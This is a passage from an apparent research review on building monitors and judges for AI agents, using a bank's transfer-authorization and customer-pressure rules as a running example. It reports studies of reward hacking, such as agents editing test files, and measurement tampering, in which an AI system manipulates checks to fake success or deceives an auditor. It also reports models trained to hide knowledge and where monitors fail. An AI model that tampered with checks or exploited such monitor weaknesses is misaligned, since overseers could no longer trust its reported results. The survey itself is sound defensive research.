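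A bias toward natural text would be a serious problem for a monitor of sales conversations, because skilled pressure sounds like ordinary salesmanship, which is common on the internet.

Larger models did better on the neutral changes but, on average, no better on the probes. The comparison covers early models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, so it is a poor basis for predictions about current ones.

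### The 15 hardest pairs

For a benchmark, Clymer and colleagues selected 15 varied pairs on which ordinary fine-tuning generalized badly. A method that matched the results of training on the target would have averaged a differential elicitation of about 48%. Fine-tuning averaged 4%, and the best of the seven methods they compared averaged 12%. On six of the 15 pairs, even that method was close to chance or below it.

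Mass mean shift, the method that generalized best, leaves the model's weights unchanged. It averages the model's internal activations over good responses and over bad ones, then uses the direction of the difference between the two averages to judge a new pair of responses. When training and test data came from the same task, it was less accurate than fine-tuning (86% against 94%), so same-task accuracy was a poor guide to which method would generalize better.

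Most of mass mean shift's lead comes from a single pair of training and test sets, in which the better response is always the shorter one in training and the longer one in the test. On that pair, mass mean shift scored 0.63 and fine-tuning scored 0.00, but random guessing would have scored 0.52. Mass mean shift avoided the shortcut of preferring shorter responses, but it learned little about which response was better.

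A more useful finding for a bank is that replacing about six of the 650 training examples with target examples completely changed the outcome in most of the cases that Clymer and colleagues examined. The pair with short and long responses was an exception, because the model kept preferring short responses even when 10% of the training examples contradicted that preference. A few dozen conversations that people have labeled for pressure might improve a monitor more than another 10,000 labeled transfers, but they might also fail to stop it from relying on a shortcut that works on the rest of the training data.

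### Later tests with unseen data

Clymer and colleagues used models from 2023 and instructions of a general kind. Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, ran a comparable test on reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the intended task. They gathered data from several research groups and trained Qwen3.5-4B on five sources at a time, then tested it on the sixth. The numbers are AUROC:

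| Held-out source | Who or what checked the labels | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic game with an editable test file | Program | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Calculations with a readable answer file | Language model | 0.977 | 0.982 |
| Code and literary questions | Nobody (the prompt requested the behavior) | 0.745 | 0.984 |
| Agents on software and research tasks | People | 0.881 | 0.937 |
| Coding agents | People | 0.716 | 0.742 |
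| Short tasks with a flawed scoring method | Language model | 0.869 | 0.729 |

The average across the six sources rose from 0.859 to 0.895, with real improvements in ranking on five and a real decline on the sixth. Both sources with human labels improved, although the hardest one barely did. Much of the average gain came from the code and literary questions. The trained monitor also became more confident in some of its wrong verdicts, which would matter to anyone who uses its score as a probability.

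General models with no monitor training did better on average than the small trained models. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite averaged 0.951 over the same six sources, and Qwen 3.5 Flash averaged 0.943. As with the models trained on proof-checker labels, choosing a stronger base model helped more than training a small one.

A second experiment in *RH-Detect* is closer to a bank's situation. Quan and colleagues trained the same model on more than 100,000 multiple-choice examples, which a program can label from an answer key. The trained monitor was nearly perfect on new multiple-choice questions, with an AUROC of 0.999. On free-form responses, however, training lowered the AUROC from 0.783 to 0.492, which is chance. Conversely, training on free-form responses lowered the AUROC on multiple-choice questions from 0.587 to 0.445. The multiple-choice questions include a lot of sycophancy and the free-form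 responses include none, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of format from the effect of the kind of misbehavior.

Detection carries over better between similar kinds of misbehavior. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on the internal activations of a reward model. A classifier trained on sycophancy also detected padding (needlessly long answers), and one trained on padding detected sycophancy. The AUROCs were 0.75 to 0.77, nearly as high as the padding classifier's 0.79 on padding itself. Transfer between either of these and cheating in code was weaker, with AUROCs of only 0.55 to 0.62. The internal representations of sycophancy and padding were also closer to each other than to those of code cheating. A bank could measure such distances before training a monitor, but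 it would need examples of pressure to do so.

Changing only the monitor's prompt carries less risk. Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, found that prompts chosen on synthetic traces also worked in more realistic environments. The scores there were 0.853 and 0.866 on a variant of AUROC that counts only low false alarm rates and gives 0.1 for random guessing. Further optimization on the synthetic traces mostly led to overfitting.

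### Why a new kind of violation is harder than a new form

These results look worse than those for reasoning steps, partly because of how they were measured. FoVer's clearest gains were in AUROC, which measures ranking without a fixed threshold, whereas the most discouraging numbers in *AutoMonitor-Bench* depend on each monitor's threshold. But ranking was also poor in the multiple-choice experiment and for the code-cheating classifiers, so thresholds explain only part of the difference.

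The more important difference is that "misbehavior", unlike "correct" in FoVer, has no fixed meaning, so the training labels define it. If those labels mark only insecure code as misbehavior, a secure program that games its tests counts as harmless. The λ term in Ben-David and colleagues' bound measures this conflict between training and test labels.

The choice of training label can even reverse a monitor's ranking. *hacktrace* (2026) compares two ways of labeling coding problems in which a model can edit the tests. One label records whether an exploit succeeded, and the other records whether the model attempted a shortcut. Monitors trained on success detected successful exploits well, with AUROCs of 0.882 to 0.987 within a problem. Their AUROCs for detecting attempts ranged from 0.133 to 0.650, and a value far below 0.5 means that the monitor usually scored honest work as more suspicious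 than an attempted shortcut. Training on attempt labels raised the range to 0.962 to 0.998. The success labels count a failed attempt as harmless, so they trained the monitor to give it a low score. A program can often check success more easily than attempts, at least when the model has not interfered with the check, as happens in measurement tampering. A bank that labeled only completed unauthorized transfers would likewise train its monitor to ignore agents that tried and failed.

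Stating one rule throughout is not enough either. Every pair in GENIES uses the rule that a response should follow the instruction, yet the models still failed many of the probes. In their training data, the response that followed the instruction was usually also more accurate, helpful and natural, so the labels rarely distinguished between these features. The solver's labels in FoVer did distinguish between such features, because a step with a true conclusion could still be labeled incorrect.

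A bank can create the same kind of separation for its checkable rules by using large transfers that have approval and small ones that break a daily limit. For the pressure rule, the useful cases would be friendly conversations that pressure the customer and blunt ones that leave the customer free to refuse, but a program that checks transfers gives both the same label.

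## Experiments: judges trained on checkable tasks and used on open-ended ones

The monitors in *AutoMonitor-Bench* had to infer from their training labels what counts as misbehavior. Other monitors are given the rule as text, and researchers often call these judges, especially when they grade answers against a written criterion. Training on many written rules clearly improves judges on new rules. In the studies that found this, however, people or stronger models supplied the labels, and the training rules included some that need judgement as well as some a program can check. When the training signal came only from code or answer keys, researchers mostly trained the model that writes the answers rather than the judge.

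### One judge, many criteria

Suppose the bank's agent writes: "Thanks so much for asking! Your card will arrive on Tuesday." A training set can pair this reply with several criteria:

| Criterion | Correct verdict | Who can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Use at most ten words | broken (there are 11) | a program |
| Name a weekday | kept | a program |
| Use a friendly tone | kept | a person |

The judge reads the criterion and the reply together and gives each verdict a probability. Training adjusts a single set of weights to make the average of this quantity as small as possible over all pairs:

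−log P(correct verdict | criterion, reply)

A pair contributes 0.11 if the judge gives the correct verdict a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if that probability is 0.1.

The formula has no fixed list of criteria, so after training a user can insert a criterion the judge has never seen. How well the judge applies it depends on what the judge learned from the other criteria. According to Baxter's theory, training on many varied criteria should help more than training on many examples of a few. In the bank's procedure, only the first two rows could be used for training, and the third would be the target.

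### Unseen constraints that code can check

Requests to chatbots often include constraints on the answer, and code can check some of them, such as "at most 100 words". In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) examined whether training on some checkable constraints helps models follow others. Their test, IFBench, has 58 constraints, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench, while even some small models scored above 80% on IFEval, an older test with 25 types of constraint. They concluded that most models had overfitted to IFEval.

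They then trained models with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a request, code scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Training used the 25 constraints from IFEval and 29 new ones, but none from IFBench. The table shows results for Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters that could already follow instructions. AlpacaEval tests models on open-ended requests, using a language model to compare their answers with those of a reference model.

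| Reward | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Code checks | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Code checks and a reward model | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

Training with code checks alone raised the score on unseen constraints (IFBench) by 19 points but lowered the score on open-ended requests (AlpacaEval) by 12. The trained models tended to put the constraint ahead of the task. Given a request for the most profitable price of a pot of flowers that also required certain keywords, the model just repeated the keywords over and over. Adding a reward model, which scores the answer as a whole, recovered most of the loss on AlpacaEval but reduced the gain on IFBench to 4.5 points.

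Many constraints contain a number, such as a maximum number of sentences. Models trained on one range of numbers and tested on another did worse than models trained on the test range, but models trained on a wider range that included the test range did as well or better. A bank that generates rules about transfer limits should therefore vary the limits widely. Pyatkin and colleagues also left whole categories of constraint out of training. Leaving out constraints on letter case or formatting barely changed the IFEval score, but leaving out those on length or keywords lowered it more. Some kinds of checkable constraint therefore seem to need training of their own.

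In all of these experiments, Pyatkin and colleagues trained the model that writes the answers and used code to judge them. A model has to understand a new constraint to satisfy it, so the gain on IFBench suggests that some understanding carries over from the training constraints to new ones. It does not show that a trained judge would notice when an answer it did not write breaks a constraint. Code can also check every constraint in IFBench, so the benchmark tests transfer only between checkable rules.

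### Code for some constraints and a model for the rest

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VerIF*, included constraints of both kinds. They call a constraint hard if code can check it and soft if it requires judgement. In a pilot study, a checker had to choose which of two responses followed an instruction better. (The test set is also called IFBench but is unrelated to Pyatkin and colleagues'.) The numbers are accuracy in percent:

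| Checker | Rejected response breaks a hard constraint | Rejected response breaks a soft constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 60.6 | 13.2 |
| QwQ-32B, a reasoning model | 31.5 | 48.1 |
| Code for hard constraints, QwQ-32B for soft ones | 61.3 | 48.1 |

The language model did worse on the constraints that code can check. It did especially badly on length and keywords, which Peng and colleagues attribute to trouble with counting. If a base model's mistakes on such constraints are mostly counting mistakes, training it as a judge on code-generated labels for them mainly teaches it to count, which does not help it recognize an unfriendly tone. Labels for the authorization rule might teach something more useful, because checking that rule requires following events through a conversation.

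Peng and colleagues then trained another version of Tülu 3, using different checkers to provide the reward. Code can check every constraint in IFEval. Multi-IF extends such constraints to several turns and languages, and CFBench covers a broad range of constraint types.

| Reward | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
| Code for hard constraints only | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |
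| QwQ-32B for soft constraints only | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| QwQ-32B for all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| Code for hard, QwQ-32B for soft | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |

Training with code alone improved the two tests of checkable constraints but left the model four points below its starting score on CFBench. Training on soft constraints alone raised the IFEval score by almost eight points, even though the reward ignored every constraint that code could check. In this experiment, training on soft constraints improved performance on checkable ones more than the reverse. The comparison favors training on soft constraints, however, because about 78% of the constraints in the training data were soft, and the code-based reward ignored them.

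QwQ-32B was slow, so Peng and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter judge using its verdicts on about 130,000 responses. A writer trained with this small model judging soft constraints did better on most tests than one trained with the model's untrained version as the judge. It scored 80.0 rather than 77.1 on IFEval, for example, but only 70.0 rather than 72.0 on CFBench. This experiment includes the comparison with the base model that a bank would need, but the judge's training labels were themselves a stronger model's judgements.

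### Safety classifiers that read a policy

Companies that moderate content face the same problem as the bank, because their rules change over time and differ between products. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) trained judges to read a written policy and a conversation and decide whether the chatbot broke any of the rules. They wrote about 500 rules by hand, expanded them to 5,000 with the help of language models, and combined these into 40,000 policies. Their test set, DynaBench, has 543 conversations, and none of its rules appear in the training data.

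GPT-4o labeled the training conversations one rule at a time, and a conversation was labeled "violated" if it broke at least one rule. The trained judge had the harder task of checking a whole policy at once. Human reviewers agreed with 92.6% of the labels in a sample of 743 difficult conversations. Checking one rule at a time is probably a sensible precaution. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) finds that even advanced models give substantially noisy verdicts on detailed criteria, and that checking several criteria in one call takes less effort but is somewhat less accurate.

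To find out which data mattered, Hoover and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, on different sets. WildGuard is a conventional test of harmful content. The scores are F1:

| Training data | WildGuard | DynaBench (new rules) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.0 | 26.7 |
| Four safety datasets | 79.6 | 33.3 |
| Varied rules | 68.0 | 75.4 |
| Half of each | 77.2 | 66.7 |

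The safety datasets had labels for harm, which Hoover and colleagues converted into simple policies such as "Do not print harmful content". Training on these policies improved the score on new rules by less than seven points, while training on varied rules improved it by almost 49. The varied rules also raised the score on harmful content by 27 points, although they did not include the usual safety categories. Both training sets had the same number of examples, and variety in the rules seems to have mattered much more than that number.

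The size of the gain is partly misleading, though. Feng and colleagues' results on DynaBench imply that about half of its conversations contain a violation, so a judge that flagged every conversation would score an F1 of about 66. The base model probably scored only 26.7 because it rarely flagged anything, especially since the 8-billion-parameter version of the same model scored 60.7 before training. Some of the improvement therefore likely comes from a lower threshold for flagging. A lower threshold can't explain all of it, because the model that Feng and colleagues trained on varied rules classified 72% of these conversations correctly, while flagging every conversation would get only about half right.

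Hoover and colleagues also tested their judge on constraints from IFEval. The judge checked answers from another model, Ministral-8B, and explained any violations, and Ministral then tried again. Ministral's accuracy rose from 57.3% to 63.8%, while feedback from three conventional safety monitors did not help. The judge was trained on labels made mostly by models and tested on criteria that code can check, whereas the bank needs the reverse. The paper also gives no result for feedback from the untrained base model, so the experiment does not show how much the training contributed.

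A program could check some of DynaBench's training rules, such as accepting returns only for orders from the last 60 days, but others need judgement, such as avoiding references to warfare. Hoover and colleagues break down their results by the length of the policy, the length of the conversation and the type of difficulty, but not by whether a program could check the rule. Their experiment therefore shows that training on a mixture of rules helps with a new mixture, but not how much the checkable rules contributed.

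OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that reads a policy and reasons about it before giving a verdict. OpenAI trained this tool with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for matching the judgements of human experts. OpenAI describes its gpt-oss-safeguard classifier as an open version of this approach but does not say where that model's training labels came from.

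OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the two open classifiers with their base models. In the main test, a classifier reads several policies at once and scores a point only if its verdict is right under all of them. The larger classifier scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for its base model, and the smaller one scored 43.6%, compared with 32.1%. A model can score this low even if its verdicts on individual policies are fairly good. With five policies and independent errors, 86% accuracy on each policy would give about 47% overall, and 80% would give about 33%. On two older moderation tests, the classifiers beat their base models by only 2.5 to 4.2 points of F1.

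The comparison shows that training improved the classifiers' use of written policies, but OpenAI does not say whether the test policies were new to them. OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples for one policy can still do better, and that gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning sometimes describes a different policy from the one it received. An auditor of a judge for the pressure rule would have to check for this mismatch, because the judge can happen to reach the correct verdict while applying another rule.

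### Rewards from an answer key and from a learned judge

*VerIF* changed both which constraints counted toward the reward and what checked them. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) separated the choice of training prompts from the choice of reward. In each run, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base with the same method on 5,000 prompts, which were competition mathematics, questions from many subjects with known answers, or everyday chat. The reward came either from a verifier, which compares the final answer with the known one, or from a reward model trained on human preferences, which scores responses without a known answer.

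| Prompts | Reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Open-ended (AlpacaEval) | Open-ended (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Many subjects | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
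| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on chat with a reward model improved performance on mathematics and code about as much as training on mathematics with a verifier. Training with a verifier also improved open-ended answers, but the gains leveled off. A model trained with a reward model on 1,000 chat prompts scored 34.8 on AlpacaEval, while one that other researchers had trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts scored only 30.3. When Yin and colleagues replaced the judge that scored the answers with a newer Gemini model, all the scores fell, but the model trained on chat kept a clear lead.

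Replacing the verifier with a reward model was not enough by itself. It added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval with mathematics prompts, compared with 12.7 with questions from many subjects. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward matters more when answers can differ in more than correctness. They could not test a verifier on chat prompts, which have no known answers, so the finding that a verifier's gains level off regardless of the prompts applies only to prompts with known answers.

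A verifier raised the AlpacaEval score in this study, whereas Pyatkin and colleagues' code checks lowered it. One likely reason is that Yin and colleagues began with a base model that scored 4.3 and had a lot to gain from any training in answering questions, while Tülu 3 was already a competent assistant. The type of check may also matter, since a helpful answer usually has to be correct but often doesn't need to contain a particular keyword.

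Training on checks can also worsen behavior that the checks do not cover. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning on four kinds of checkable task to improve a model for English and eight Indian languages. Mathematics, science and instruction-following improved. But no reward required the model to answer in the language of the question, and on a reading test in Indian languages, the share of answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. The model could probably still read these languages, because the remaining answers in the right script were more accurate than before. In a separate experiment, a reward for using the right language fixed the problem.

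The reward model in Yin and colleagues' study is itself a judge, though it reads no written criterion. It was trained on human preferences and scored mathematical answers well enough to replace an answer key in training. This is transfer from judgement to checkable tasks. The study doesn't test transfer in the other direction, because it includes no judge trained on checkable tasks. The writer's plateau on open-ended tasks is only indirect evidence against such transfer. A verifier gives a tactful answer and a rude one the same score if both end in the same number, so the writer isn't trained to prefer the tactful one. A judge trained on the same labels wouldn't be trained to distinguish them either, but it might have learned the difference in pretraining and apply it when given a written criterion about tact. Testing the writer's answers can't show whether a judge would do this.

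### Judges trained on checkable tasks

Moonshot AI's technical report on its model Kimi K2 (2025) describes a procedure close to the bank's. During reinforcement learning, K2 also acted as a critic that compared its own answers to subjective requests with one another, using written criteria such as clarity and relevance. Moonshot kept updating this critic with results from tasks that have checkable answers, intending to ground its subjective judgements in objective results and carry improvements from checkable tasks over to subjective ones. K2's benchmark scores reflect all of its training, not just the critic. To measure the transfer by itself, Moonshot would have to compare critics with and without these updates on the same subjective answers.

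A more accurate judge does not always provide better rewards, even on checkable tasks. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, studied models that decide whether a mathematical answer matches the known one when the two look different, such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". A small model judged the answers that a rule-based program had failed to match. Training on labeled examples raised the share of correct answers it recognized from 49% to 62% and lowered the share of its acceptances that were wrong. But when the judges were used to provide rewards, a writer model trained with the original judge averaged 57.3 on mathematics tests, while one trained with the more accurate judge averaged 55.6. Writers had learned to exploit patterns that some trained judges wrongly accepted. This matters less for a bank that only audits finished conversations, but it would matter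 if the bank also used the monitor's verdicts to train the agent.

Some studies that seem to test the bank's procedure use "verifiable" in a different sense, because their labels contain judgements about quality that a formal oracle could not have supplied. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, turned about 20,000 pairs of responses into questions asking which response was better. A program grades the model's choice by comparing it with a preference already recorded in the data. Training on these questions improved the models' own writing, with average scores 2.6 and 3.29 points higher than after ordinary training with a reward model. Zhang and colleagues also had to add a small reward-model term, because training on the questions alone made the models' answers very short. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges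 in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains judges with what it calls verifiable rewards, but these measure agreement with the scores of a stronger judge.

Yang and colleagues, in their survey of training beyond human supervision, distinguish answer keys, for which people supply the known answer to each task, from learned judges, which are trained on human judgements and can be reused on new tasks. The bank is meant to produce a reusable judge without those human judgements.

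A limited search found no 2026 study that trained a judge to apply written rules, used only checkable criteria in training, and then compared the judge with its base model on criteria that need judgement. The closest result is from the multiple-choice experiment in *RH-Detect*, where training on labels from an answer key reduced detection to chance level on free-form responses. But that monitor looked for one broad kind of misbehavior and did not have to apply a new written rule.

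Researchers could run the missing comparison with existing materials. They could sort DynaBench's training rules by whether a program can check them, and have people review the sorting, since language models tend to classify rules that require judgement as checkable. They would then train one copy of a model on the checkable rules, with labels from code, and another on the same number of examples under judgement rules. Both copies and the base model would be tested on new judgement rules, using AUROC to distinguish better ranking from a tendency to flag more often. If only the second copy did better than the base model, variety in the rules would not be enough, and at least some of the labels would have to come from judgement.

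## Constructed tests: when the check passes and the rule is still broken

Even if a program labels every training trace correctly, a monitor may learn to predict whether the program's check passes rather than whether the agent kept the rule. Both predictions fit the training labels equally well. They differ only when the check passes although the agent broke the rule. Researchers have built datasets that contain such cases, with the true labels hidden from training. On some of these datasets, monitors became good at telling false successes from genuine ones. But the method that usually worked best needs several checks of the same outcome, which a bank may not have for pressure.

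### Two monitors that agree on every training trace

Suppose the bank's oracle reads an approval field in the database, and the field is accurate in every training trace. One monitor learns to check whether a supervisor authorized the transfer, while another learns to check whether the field is filled in.

| Trace | Supervisor authorized it | Field filled in | Approval monitor | Field monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
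| Training | yes | yes | kept | kept |
| Training | no | no | broken | broken |
| New | no | yes, by the agent | broken | kept |

Neither monitor makes a mistake in training, so the labels cannot distinguish them. On the pressure rule, checking what really happened, as the approval monitor does, would still be useful. The field monitor would have no program to imitate, so it might look for whatever a script would plausibly search for, such as pushy phrases.

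This argument comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report by the Alignment Research Center. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One model predicts what a camera will show after a series of actions, and an added component, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can label simple scenarios correctly, so the developers train the reporter on those. They hope it will also answer correctly in scenarios too complicated for people to follow.

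Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that training could produce. The "direct translator" translates the prediction model's information about the diamond into human terms. The "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would conclude. In simple scenarios that person is right, so both reporters give the same answers and fit the training data equally well. If the camera shows a diamond that is no longer there, only the direct translator reports the theft.

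Labeling mistakes favor the human simulator, because it reproduces them. Labels from the bank's faulty authorization formula would likewise favor a monitor that imitates the formula over one that has learned the rule. With an accurate oracle, both monitors would fit the labels equally well. Training might then favor the simpler one, and a script of a few lines is probably easier to imitate than a person.

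Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that translating is a more natural solution than human simulation, but they want a method that works even in the worst case. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers depend strongly on the prediction model's internal state. A human simulator could satisfy this requirement without becoming more honest, by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the events that fit the video.

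### Trusted and untrusted cases

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the diamond example into an experiment. In measurement tampering, an AI system manipulates several measurements so that they all indicate a success that did not happen. Roger and colleagues constructed the cases themselves instead of training an agent to tamper, so they knew the truth about each one.

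Each case in their main dataset is a short Python program that begins with a list, the vault, containing a diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" then act on the vault, and three checks follow. One tests whether the shiniest object in the vault matches a diamond, another tests whether the hardest object does, and the third looks for the word "Diamond" in the vault's printed description. The monitor reads the program but not the results of the checks.

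| Set | Checks passed | Is the diamond there? | Training cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | all | yes | 2,500 |
| Trusted | none | no | 2,500 |
| Untrusted | all | yes (genuine success) | 8,000 |
| Untrusted | all | no (false success) | 2,000 |
| Untrusted | some | almost never | 3,000 |
| Untrusted | none | almost never | 7,000 |

The 5,000 trusted cases combine actions from 29 easy templates, for which the checks are always right. They correspond to the traces where the bank can rely on its oracle. The 20,000 untrusted cases also use 76 harder templates. False successes make up 10% of the untrusted cases and 20% of those that pass every check, and the training data doesn't mark them.

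Roger and colleagues scored monitors only on cases that pass every check, so their AUROC measures how well a monitor ranks genuine successes above false ones. A monitor that perfectly imitated the checks would give all these cases the same score, for an AUROC of 0.5.

They built three more datasets with the same structure. In the stories dataset, an AI system plans to reach a profit target and may deceive the auditor. GPT-4 predicts what the auditor would find in three inspections, and its answer to whether the money is really there is used as the correct label. The text dataset asks whether a passage meets a certain condition, and the checks look for changes that meeting the condition would have triggered. In the code dataset, the checks are test cases, and the question is whether the function is correct on all inputs. The trusted set for code contains only functions of up to four lines.

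### Methods for detecting false successes

Most of the methods start from a prediction model, a small pretrained language model that Roger and colleagues fine-tuned to predict the result of each check. To predict that a check will pass without a diamond, such a model may have to keep track of the diamond. A probe, a simple linear classifier that reads the model's internal activations, might then be able to extract that information. The methods differ mainly in what they train the classifier to distinguish:

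| Method | Training task |
|---|---|
| Trusted fine-tuning (baseline) | Successes from failures, on trusted cases only |
| Fine-tuning on everything (baseline) | Cases that pass every check from the rest |
| Trusted probe | Trusted successes from trusted failures, using the prediction model's activations |
| Probing for evidence of tampering | Trusted cases from untrusted cases in which the checks disagree |
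| Dirtiness probing | Trusted successes from untrusted cases that pass every check |
| Probing after concept erasure | Trusted successes from trusted failures, after removing the direction in the activations that indicates whether every check passes |
| Exclusion fine-tuning | Cases that pass every check from the rest, leaving out the untrusted cases that pass them all |

Trusted fine-tuning is the closest to the bank's procedure, because it uses only the oracle's labels, and only where they are reliable. Probing for evidence of tampering instead relies on attempts to manipulate the checks that succeed only in part. These attempts leave the checks contradicting one another, and a classifier that recognizes them may also recognize the attempts that fully succeed.

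Roger and colleagues also trained classifiers on the hidden true labels. This gives a ceiling, an estimate of how well a method could do if it could train on those labels.

### Scores on the four datasets

On the diamond data, probing for evidence of tampering had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95, depending on the analysis. Dirtiness probing reached 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. The same approach did less well elsewhere:

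| Dataset | Best method | Compared with the simple baselines | Compared with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamonds | Evidence of tampering (0.93–0.95) | Much better | Close, by most of the paper's descriptions |
| Stories | Evidence of tampering (0.86) | Much better | Far below a nearly perfect ceiling |
| Text | Evidence of tampering | Better | Clearly below |
| Code | Simple baselines | – | Far below |

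On the diamonds, the paper's summary says that four methods come close to the ceiling, but its results section says that none does.

Probes trained on the trusted stories did worse than chance. Some feature that indicated success in the simple stories must have been more common among the false successes in the complicated stories than among the real ones. A bank that trained its monitor only on clear-cut transfers could make the same mistake without noticing, because the monitor would do well on every trace the oracle can grade.

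Probing for evidence of tampering fails on the code dataset. A function that passes some tests and fails others usually just has a bug, so disagreement between the tests is not a sign of tampering. The prediction model was also weak there, predicting test results with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.80, compared with more than 0.9 for the checks on diamonds and stories.

For the authorization rule, a bank could create several checks by comparing the approval field with the supervisor's login records and messages. Creating several checks for the pressure rule is harder. A reviewer of the accompanying post, *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, objects that robust and redundant measurements do not exist for most important tasks. A phrase search, a complaint count and a customer survey all give some evidence of pressure, but they would often disagree without any tampering, just as a buggy function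 can pass some tests and fail others.

Roger and colleagues also found a way to choose a threshold without true labels. They modeled the scores of cases that pass every check as a mixture of two bell curves, one for false successes and one for genuine ones. They aimed for a miss rate of 5% and got 3.8% and 3.5% with the two best probes on the diamond data. They expect this to be harder on real data, where the scores may form more than two clusters. The method would probably fail if only 1% of the cases were false, because the smaller curve would be hard to see.

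### Quirky language models

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created the ambiguity in another way. They fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name Bob does. In the addition task, for instance, a model prompted with Bob's name is trained to accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it should reject 21 + 34 = 55 and accept 21 + 34 = 65. They fine-tuned eight pretrained models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 quirky models.

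The main test is to train a probe on Alice's prompts from the easiest quarter of the dataset and apply it to Bob's prompts from the hardest quarter. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model will give, so the probe could learn to recognize either the truth or the model's next output. Only testing it on Bob's prompts can show which it learned.

The best probe had an average AUROC of 0.79 for the truth on Bob's hard questions. A probe trained to predict Bob's own answers scored 0.53, which serves as the floor. The ceiling was 0.87, from a probe trained on true labels in Alice's prompts. The share of the gap that the best probe recovered is

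(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53),

or about three quarters. It was 92% for judging the sentiment of reviews but only 49% for subtraction and 40% for science questions. These shares leave out two datasets on which floor and ceiling were almost the same.

Probes trained on identical labels learned different things depending on which layer's activations they read. Probes on middle layers mostly followed the truth, while some on later layers followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer whose AUROC on the training task, measured above chance, was at least 95% of the best layer's. This method needs no labels from Bob's prompts, so a bank could use it to choose a layer based on transfers, though that layer might not suit the pressure rule.

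Methods that need no labels did worse. One of them, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction in the activations that classifies a statement and its negation in opposite ways. It recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all questions, including the hard ones it was meant to help with.

Mallen and colleagues also trained detectors of unusual model behavior, using only Alice's easy questions. The detectors distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. But EleutherAI, the research group behind the quirky models, points out in its *MAD research update* that a detector can do this perfectly just by noticing the name. The group then built a harder version with many names, using different ones in the trusted data and the test data.

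*MechELK* (2026) still includes quirky models among its three benchmarks for methods that search a model's activations for knowledge. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they know it. Their best methods made the model continue from a prewritten opening and did not need access to its activations. These methods help an auditor who questions the model directly, but not a monitor that only reads finished conversations.

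### What known truth and a designed gap allow

The designers of these tests know the truth, so they can measure the miss rate on cases where the check is wrong and the distance to the ceiling, neither of which a bank can measure. They can also vary one condition at a time. Roger and colleagues changed the proportion of false successes and found that probing for evidence of tampering stayed accurate throughout. Their methods did about as well on programs with action templates absent from training as on familiar ones. GENIES used known answers for a similar purpose, but its pairs of tasks did not include a checker that could be wrong.

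A good score can still depend on how the designers made the gap between the check and the rule. When Roger and colleagues replaced Python's keywords and many common words with arbitrary letters, the scores on the diamond data hardly changed, so the models apparently relied more on patterns in the generated programs than on what they had learned about code in pretraining. A monitor for the pressure rule would have to rely on pretraining.

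In the diamond test, a classifier that detects interference with the checks can also score as well as one that detects a missing diamond. This is because the evaluation data leave out genuine successes in which at least one check would have passed even without the diamond. Roger and colleagues consider either kind of classifier useful for discouraging tampering. But an agent can pressure a customer without interfering with any record, and a tampering detector would not catch this.

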